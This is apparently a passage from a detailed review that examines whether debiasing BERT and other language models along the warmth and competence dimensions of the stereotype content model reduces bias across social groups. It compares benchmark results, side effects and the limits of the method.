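Omrani and colleagues report three SEAT tests for race, three for gender and two for religion. Averaging the effect sizes for each attribute, without their signs, gives:

| | Original | DPCE gender | DPCE religion | DPCE SCM | ADEPT gender | ADEPT religion | ADEPT SCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Gender | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
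| Religion | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.30 |

On race, the SCM version is the best of the three with either algorithm. With DPCE it cut the average effect by over 40%, but the same model became much more biased about race on CrowS-Pairs. On StereoSet it improved slightly, with its SS for race falling from 57.1 to 55.9. Because the benchmarks disagree, a result from only one of them could be misleading.

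On gender, none of the six models has a lower average than the original, not even the two meant to remove gender bias. The SCM version with ADEPT doubled the original's average.

Some of this is probably noise. Yang and colleagues had earlier run ADEPT with gender words on the same BERT model and got an effect of 0.12 on the test of names with career and family words. Omrani and colleagues got 0.70 with the same settings but different training sentences. That gap is larger than most of the differences between the gender, religion and SCM versions. Charles Yu and Heng Ji worked on both the ADEPT paper and the 2023 paper, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the gap.

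### Choosing the number of sentences

DPCE turned out to be very sensitive to how many sentences it trains on. Omrani and colleagues tried four amounts for each version and kept the one with the highest overall ICAT. They then reported ICAT as a result. These are the overall scores for all twelve runs:

| Sentences | Gender | Religion | SCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46.7 | **69.0** | 66.3 |
| 500 | **71.0** | 64.5 | **72.9** |
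| 1,000 | 68.3 | 46.1 | 71.6 |
| 5,000 | 52.0 | 57.5 | 33.2 |

The selected runs are in bold. Only three of the twelve beat the original BERT's 69.5. With 5,000 sentences, the SCM version scored 33.2, well below random guessing. Its SS was a nearly ideal 46.9, but its LMS was 35.4, so it usually scored nonsense higher than either meaningful option.

The selection was at least fair, because each version got the same four attempts. The SCM version beat the gender version at three of the four amounts, so the ranking under DPCE may well be real. The size of the improvement over the original is more doubtful, because picking the best of four scores on a benchmark tends to exaggerate the result. Someone debiasing a model for a group without a benchmark would also have no way to choose the amount, and a bad choice could ruin the model.

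Omrani and colleagues also report no BERT debiased with 100 random adjectives, which would help show whether the SCM version depends on its choice of words. Kaneko and Bollegala ran the equivalent check for DPCE on a smaller BERT, with words drawn at random from their combined attribute and neutral lists. They used the inference test of Dev, Li and colleagues, in which a sentence about an accountant should imply nothing about gender. The share of sentence pairs that the model judged neutral with a probability of at least 0.7 rose from 83.2% to 89.3% with properly chosen words and to 87.0% with random ones. So about three-fifths of the gain did not depend on assigning the words to the right lists. Kaneko and Bollegala still concluded that the choice of words is essential, since random words did not help the other models they tried.

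### What debiasing cost BERT

Omrani and colleagues write that all their models did about as well as the original, or better, on all five GLUE tasks they used. This is true of the ADEPT models, to within about a point, but not of the DPCE models. With DPCE, the score on RTE, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 73.3 to 61.4 for the gender version and 68.2 for the religion version, but only to 72.6 for the SCM version. The paper does not discuss this advantage of the SCM version.

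On WNLI, a task of working out what a pronoun refers to, scores under DPCE fell from 56.3 to 47.9 for both the gender and SCM versions. The reported scores match fractions of 71, the number of questions in WNLI's development set, so the drop is only six questions. Several models in Kaneko and Bollegala's results also score 56.3, which suggests that these models were giving the same answer every time and had little ability on this task to lose.

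### Do the benchmarks measure bias?

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs had already drawn criticism when Omrani and colleagues used them. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 tests from each part of the two datasets and checked them for flaws. In these samples, only 6% of StereoSet's fill-in-the-blank tests, none of its next-sentence tests and 3% of the CrowS-Pairs tests had no flaws. Ignoring basic problems such as misspellings and inconsistent wording raised these figures only to 10%, 9% and 7%.

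Their title comes from a StereoSet item labelled as a test of racial stereotypes. The item opens with a sentence about liking Norwegian salmon, and the model must choose between an exchange student who stars in art shows and one who stars at football. A CrowS-Pairs item compares a Scottish racehorse with an American one. StereoSet also regularly treats nationality as race, which matters for the race results above.

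Blodgett and colleagues also object to the scoring. Neither benchmark's creators justify treating a score of 50 as the mark of an unbiased model, and some anti-stereotypes are themselves false or offensive, so a good model should not rate them as likely as the stereotypes. All items count equally, so one about a horse affects the score as much as one about a slur. The metrics also lack a test of statistical significance, although Omrani and colleagues partly made up for this by running each model ten times.

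Despite these flaws, a large and consistent difference between two models could still be meaningful if the bad items only added noise. But most of the differences here are a few points, and on race the benchmarks give conflicting results about the direction of the difference. Omrani and colleagues acknowledge substantial differences between benchmarks and warn against taking low scores as evidence that bias is completely gone.

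Even a sound benchmark of this kind would measure associations inside a model, not how its use affects people. Yang and colleagues admit that they cannot say whether lowering such scores reduces discrimination. They cite Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, who argued against the link, but note that this work relied on a single test, the word-vector version of SEAT. To settle the question for the SCM version, researchers would have to use the debiased BERT in an application, such as the hate-speech classifier that Davani and colleagues studied, and count the false alarms for each group.

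Researchers still use both benchmarks on newer models, but with more caution. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) applied them to language models with two to four billion parameters, but warned that a low bias score doesn't necessarily mean a model is capable, well calibrated or useful in realistic, ambiguous situations. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) used StereoSet's four domains to study side effects, and argued that reducing one targeted bias can make others worse. That would strengthen the case for a method that doesn't target one group at a time, although in the BERT experiment the SCM version had the clearest such side effect, on the CrowS-Pairs race items.

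## Why the method reaches several groups, and where it may not

In Omrani and colleagues' BERT experiments, SCM words lowered most bias scores for several groups at once, but gender words often did too. Two other studies help explain why. In *A Robust Bias Mitigation Procedure Based on the Stereotype Content Model*, Ungless, Rafferty and colleagues (2022) tested whether BERT associates the names of particular groups with warmth and competence. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Guo, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked why separating words like "nurse" from words like "kind" should affect gender bias.

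### Separating names from warmth and competence

Ungless and colleagues adapted DPCE, the method that fine-tunes a model until two sets of words are unrelated, and applied it to a smaller version of BERT. The first set contained the 32 most frequent words at each pole of warmth and competence. The second contained first names instead of neutral words such as "doctor": 20 typical of African Americans, 20 of European Americans and 10 of Mexican American women. Training pushed the names away from the warmth and competence words, while a second term in the loss kept those words close to their original vectors.

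They measured bias with a relative of SEAT that takes its sentences from Reddit and combines the effect sizes from many contexts. The names in the test were not the ones used in training. A positive score means that the European American names are closer to the favourable words:

| Words compared | White vs Black names, before | After | White men's vs Mexican American women's names, before | After |
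|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm–cold | 0.77 | −0.12 | 0.43 | −0.03 |
| Competent–incompetent | 0.67 | −0.18 | 0.51 | −0.04 |
| Pleasant–unpleasant | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Specific stereotypes of white men and Mexican American women | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.08 |

Fraser and colleagues had placed groups on the SCM plane using the stereotypes people wrote about them, but had not measured the group names themselves. The "before" columns show that these names were closer to cold and incompetent words.

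The falls in the top two rows are less surprising, because training targeted those associations directly. The bottom row is a better test, since words such as "feisty" were not used in training. Ungless and colleagues conclude that debiasing at the abstract level of warmth and competence also weakens more specific stereotypes. But the specific words may partly have measured a general negative association. Before debiasing, the stereotypes of Mexican American women were more strongly tied to Black names (0.71) than to the names of Mexican American women (0.50).

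Ungless and colleagues call their method "demographic agnostic". It doesn't need a list of stereotypes for each group, but someone still has to supply names for each group and decide which group is marginalised. The researchers hoped a language model could eventually generate these names from prompts such as "I am proud to identify as".

Ungless and colleagues did not use StereoSet or CrowS-Pairs, which is probably why Omrani and colleagues objected to their evaluation. Both benchmarks are flawed, though, so leaving them out seems a smaller problem than not comparing the method with an alternative. Ungless and colleagues trained no model with group-specific stereotypes or random words, so their results can't show whether warmth and competence work better than another choice. They checked ordinary language ability with GLUE, where most scores barely changed. The largest change was on WNLI,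 from 32.4% to 42.3%, or seven more correct answers out of 71. They suggest the model may have been less distracted by stereotypes, but both scores are worse than guessing.

### How SCM words can affect gender bias

Guo and colleagues returned to the large BERT model and the usual neutral words. They first repaired a fault in DPCE. The part of its loss that preserves the model's abilities covers only sentences with attribute words, so neutral words can lose much of their meaning. When they debiased for gender with DPCE, the language modelling score (LMS) on StereoSet's gender items stayed near 85, but the overall LMS fell from 84.4 to 70.6. Their version, ε-DPCE, also limits how far the vectors in sentences with neutral words can move, and kept the overall LMS at 79.3.

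With this method they trained three models, each of which separated a different pair of word sets:

| | Gender SS | Gender ICAT | Overall LMS | Overall SS | Overall ICAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.24 | 63.63 | 84.40 | 58.83 | 69.50 |
| Gender words from neutral words | 59.95 | 67.65 | 79.30 | 54.00 | 72.96 |
| SCM words from neutral words | 61.06 | 66.60 | 84.34 | 55.59 | 74.91 |
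| Gender words from SCM words | 58.44 | 70.64 | 82.84 | 55.21 | 74.21 |

Debiasing with gender words reduced gender bias more than debiasing with SCM words did. The SCM version had the highest overall ICAT score because of its language modeling score (LMS). Its overall stereotype score was further from the ideal of 50 than the gender-word version's, so it preserved the language model better but removed less bias overall.

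Guo and colleagues propose that SCM debiasing breaks the link between "she" and "nurse" indirectly. If both words are associated with warmth, they have something in common, and taking the warmth out of "nurse" removes it. To check this, they drew a map of words in SCM space. A word's horizontal position is

(*C* − *I*) / (*C* + *I*)

where *C* is the sum of its squared inner products with competent words and *I* the same sum for incompetent words. The vertical position uses warm and cold words in the same way, and a further step calibrates both. In the model debiased with SCM words, the neutral words gathered near the centre of the map, and male and female words also moved closer together. The map is a rough instrument, because squaring discards the sign: a word that points directly away from "competent" counts as strongly associated with it.

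Some simple algebra, which is not in their paper, shows what this account predicts. Split each vector into a part that lies along warmth and competence and a part that does not. The association between two words is then a sum:

⟨nurse, she⟩ = ⟨nurse, she⟩ along warmth and competence + ⟨nurse, she⟩ along everything else

Suppose the link between "nurse" and gender is the sum of a warmth and competence part, 0.3, and a remainder, 0.5. Ideal debiasing with the stereotype content model (SCM) removes the first part and leaves 0.5. Ideal gender debiasing removes the whole link, but does nothing about the link between "nurse" and, say, a nationality. SCM debiasing also removes the warmth and competence part of that link, even though no one specified the nationality. This would explain why SCM words reduce bias for several groups, and why gender words reduce gender bias more than SCM words do.

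The account explains the third model less well. Separating gender words from SCM words also removes only the first term, so it should do no better on gender than separating gender words from neutral words directly, but it had the best gender score of all. Guo and colleagues had predicted only that this model would reduce bias, and they count its success as support. The same result would be expected if this kind of fine-tuning lowers the stereotype score for almost any two sets of words. Kaneko and Bollegala had achieved much of DPCE's gain with random words on a smaller BERT, and Guo and colleagues ran no such control. They also give one score per model with no measure of spread, so a difference of 1.5 points may mean little.

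### The group knowledge in the neutral words

Guo and colleagues think SCM debiasing affects more than one group because some of the neutral words carry stereotypes about several groups. Their example is "CEO". People picture a CEO as both white and male, so weakening the word's association with competence should reduce both racial and gender bias.

They tested the idea by taking words away. For every neutral word, they calculated the strength of its association with gender words and with religion words. They took the top words on each ranking, dropped those that appeared on both, and treated the rest as specific to gender or to religion. Then they repeated the SCM debiasing without one of these sets:

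| Stereotype score (ideal 50) | Original | All neutral words | Without gender-specific words | Without religion-specific words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 63.24 | 61.06 | 62.38 | 62.20 |
| Religion | 59.94 | 59.28 | 58.36 | 60.89 |
| Overall | 58.83 | 55.59 | 57.16 | 57.68 |

SCM debiasing lost more than half of its effect on gender without the gender-specific words, and its religion score was worse than the original model's without the religion-specific words. Guo and colleagues conclude that the neutral words help the method work across groups.

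The gender result is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing religion-specific words worsened the gender score just as much. Perhaps any shorter list works less well. Removing the same number of words at random would have tested this. The religion scores do follow the predicted pattern, since removing gender-specific words did not worsen them. But StereoSet has very few religion items. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* reports 78 of the next-sentence kind, so a difference of 1.6 points is little more than one answer.

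The list itself is more persuasive than the test. Much of the list, which Guo and colleagues print in full, alternates between feminine and masculine stereotypes: "assistant" and "tycoon", "beautiful" and "trucker", "beauty" and "welder". Later entries include "nurse", "homemaker", "cheerleader", "makeup" and "football". Omrani and colleagues also took their neutral words from earlier debiasing work, citing Kaneko and Bollegala, who used theirs to remove gender bias. Four words on Guo and colleagues' list ("aggressive", "ambitious", "graceful" and "submissive") are also among their SCM words, so training was meant to make each one unrelated to itself.

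The SCM version for BERT is therefore group-agnostic only in its attribute words. Its neutral words still reflect knowledge about groups, mostly about gender. This could also help explain why gender words, SCM words and even religion words all lowered gender bias on StereoSet in Omrani and colleagues' experiments, since every version worked on the same gendered vocabulary. For religion, "terrorist" is about the only obvious stereotype among the neutral words. A group whose stereotypes have nothing to do with jobs, beauty or sport would probably benefit less, and someone would have to find out what people say about that group to help it.

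The objection does not apply to word embeddings, because linear and partial projection change every word in the vocabulary and need no neutral list. Researchers could try to bring BERT closer to this by using thousands of ordinary words as neutral words. That would test how well the method works without hidden group knowledge, but it would also change more of the model.

### Are two dimensions enough?

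Even with a perfect neutral list, SCM debiasing would leave stereotypes that have little to do with warmth or competence. Ungless and colleagues cite research by Savaş and colleagues (2021) suggesting that the SCM may not adequately capture stereotypes of immigrant groups, and they suggest adding dimensions such as diligence. The rival agency–beliefs–communion model would add beliefs.

*A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models* (Nicolas and Caliskan, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on what the two dimensions miss. Gandalf Nicolas is also the first author of the dictionaries that supplied the SCM words. He and Caliskan asked ChatGPT 3.5, Llama 3 and Mixtral for 50 characteristics that most Americans would associate with each of 87 social categories, such as nurses and Muslims, and sorted the answers with an expanded set of dictionaries. Warmth and competence covered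 about 54% of the answers from ChatGPT and Mixtral and 63% of those from Llama 3. A taxonomy of 14 dimensions, including beliefs, status, appearance, emotion and health, covered 88% to 94%.

Warmth and competence were still the most common content. Beliefs made up about 10% of ChatGPT's answers and health under 4%. Nicolas and Caliskan found that using fewer answers would not have meaningfully changed how common each dimension was overall, even though asking for as many as 50 characteristics might seem to force a model into unusual answers. The mix did shift along ChatGPT's lists, with sociability rising from 7.8% of first answers to 17.5% of fiftieth answers. In a later version of the study, *What Are Chatbots' Stereotypes About?* (2025), they added ChatGPT 4.5 and again found 14 dimensions. They warn that debiasing along only a few dimensions could leave some harms unidentified.

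Nicolas and Caliskan tested whether the extra dimensions matter or are just frequent by trying to predict how positively each model rated a group overall. For ChatGPT, the positivity of the group's listed characteristics explained 24% of the variation, and adding the taxonomy raised this to 53%. For Llama 3 the gain was much smaller, from 29% to 34%. The comparison was with positivity alone, and the taxonomy includes the components of warmth and competence, so these figures do not show how much the other dimensions add to the SCM.

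Supporters of the SCM have two replies. In their 2022 preprint, Omrani and colleagues justified choosing the model partly by its record in predicting how people feel and behave towards other groups. Coverage is not the only test, because a dimension can account for many answers without leading to much discrimination. They also cite Ellemers and colleagues (2020) for the claim that the competing theories can be aligned. The claim carries some weight because that paper's authors include both Fiske, of the SCM, and Koch, of the beliefs model.

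Neither reply helps much with debiasing, however. Psychologists can agree on how their theories relate and still need a beliefs dimension to describe some stereotypes. A direction built from "smart"–"stupid" will not remove an association between a religious group and "conservative" unless the directions happen to overlap. The practical answer would be to add a few pairs such as "conservative"–"liberal" and see whether bias against religious groups falls further. But each added direction removes more information from the vectors, which is the problem the SCM version was meant to avoid.

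The SCM can still be useful for groups that standard word lists leave out. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) found that survey questions based on the SCM drew more negative stereotypes of these minorities from both people and language models, and that the models' stories also contained stereotypes. This supports using the SCM to detect bias, which doesn't require it to cover every stereotype.

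A different objection applies even within the two dimensions. *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models* (Nicolas and Caliskan, 2024) distinguishes whether a stereotype is high or low on a dimension from how much of the stereotype is about that dimension. Americans rate nurses and doctors as similarly warm and competent, but when describing them freely, they talk mostly about the warmth of nurses and the competence of doctors. ChatGPT likewise wrote more about sociability when describing women and more about assertiveness when describing men.

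Nicolas and Caliskan write that existing debiasing methods address only whether a stereotype is high or low. This seems right for projection, which removes the difference between "smart" and "stupid" but not their shared connection to intelligence. It also seems right for ADEPT, which only balances the high and low poles. DPCE may be an exception, since making "doctor" unrelated to both poles could also weaken its association with intelligence as a topic.

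### Side effects on other groups

In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara looked for side effects of group-specific debiasing in ten generative models with one to seven billion parameters. They applied four techniques to each model, targeting gender, race, religion or profession, and scored every model on all four categories.

Two of the techniques are closely related to linear projection. They find a direction from pairs such as "He is" and "She is" and subtract it from the model's internal vectors while it runs. The others are an instruction to avoid stereotypes and a method that edits some of the model's parameters. The ICAT score for the targeted attribute improved significantly in only 20.6% of cases, while scores on other attributes declined significantly in 31.5% of checks. For example, targeting race lowered ICAT by an average of 1.7 points on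 race and 3.2 on profession.

Some of these declines probably reflect damage to the model rather than stronger stereotypes, since seven of the ten models lost language ability on average. But Chand and colleagues also found many cases in which the stereotype score improved on the target and worsened elsewhere. They think models learn gender, race and religion as overlapping concepts, so changing one disturbs the others. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) similarly concludes that steering models with personas, a different technique, redistributes bias rather than reducing it.

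This is good evidence against checking only the targeted group, but weaker evidence for the SCM, which the study did not test. Side effects can also be helpful. In Omrani and colleagues' StereoSet results, gender words improved the race and religion scores. On CrowS-Pairs, the same gender version of DPCE made the religion score slightly worse, by about two pairs out of 105, far less than the SCM version's decline on race. SCM words target no particular group, so the effect on every group is in a sense a side effect. Someone using them would need to check more groups than with a gender list, including groups for which no benchmark exists.

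### Tests beyond BERT

Guo and colleagues also tried a newer generative model, Llama-3.2-1B, but only with gender words. With ε-DPCE, its gender SS fell from 71.8 to 60.8 and its overall LMS fell from 93.3 to 87.3. The algorithm can therefore work on a small generative model, with some loss of language modeling ability, but this test doesn't show whether SCM words would work as well.

No one seems to have applied SCM debiasing to chat models yet. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, review the later work, including Garbat and colleagues' projection in BERT and Zhu and colleagues' method for sentiment analysis, but describe no test on a chat model. A first test would not be hard on a model whose internal vectors are accessible. Chand and colleagues' projection techniques already run on such models,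 and researchers could replace "He is" and "She is" with pairs for warmth and competence.

People who can use a model only through its chat window can't remove a dimension from its vectors, but they can give it instructions. Like the stereotype-content approach, *Debias It Yourself* (2026) draws on psychology, but it turns psychological interventions into procedures that change how a model answers. Guided self-revision, in which a model reworks its own answer, produced the most consistent gains.

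El Kacemi and colleagues' experiment is one of the few to test how an SCM-inspired method affects a model's decisions. They trained LegalBERT, a version of BERT for legal text, to predict which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights were at issue in a case, and added a penalty based on 38 pairs of warmth and competence words. They compared how often the model predicted each article for documents with and without words that indicate gender or ethnicity. The average gap hardly changed, from 0.149 to 0.156 for gender and from 0.119 to 0.117 for ethnicity. A penalty based on gender pairs such as "man" and "woman" did not reduce the gender gap either.

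This is weak evidence about Omrani and colleagues' method, because the penalty does almost the opposite. It pushes the two words in each pair further apart, whereas SCM debiasing tries to make the difference between them irrelevant. El Kacemi and colleagues caution that their method does not directly implement projection-based debiasing. The measure of gender bias was also poor, since 931 of the 1,000 test documents contained a gender keyword.

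El Kacemi and colleagues ran the kind of control missing from the BERT experiments with SCM words. They shuffled the SCM words into random pairs and trained the model again. As before, accuracy and fairness stayed about the same, and explanations of the model's predictions became less faithful to how it reached them. The penalty's effect therefore did not depend on warmth and competence.
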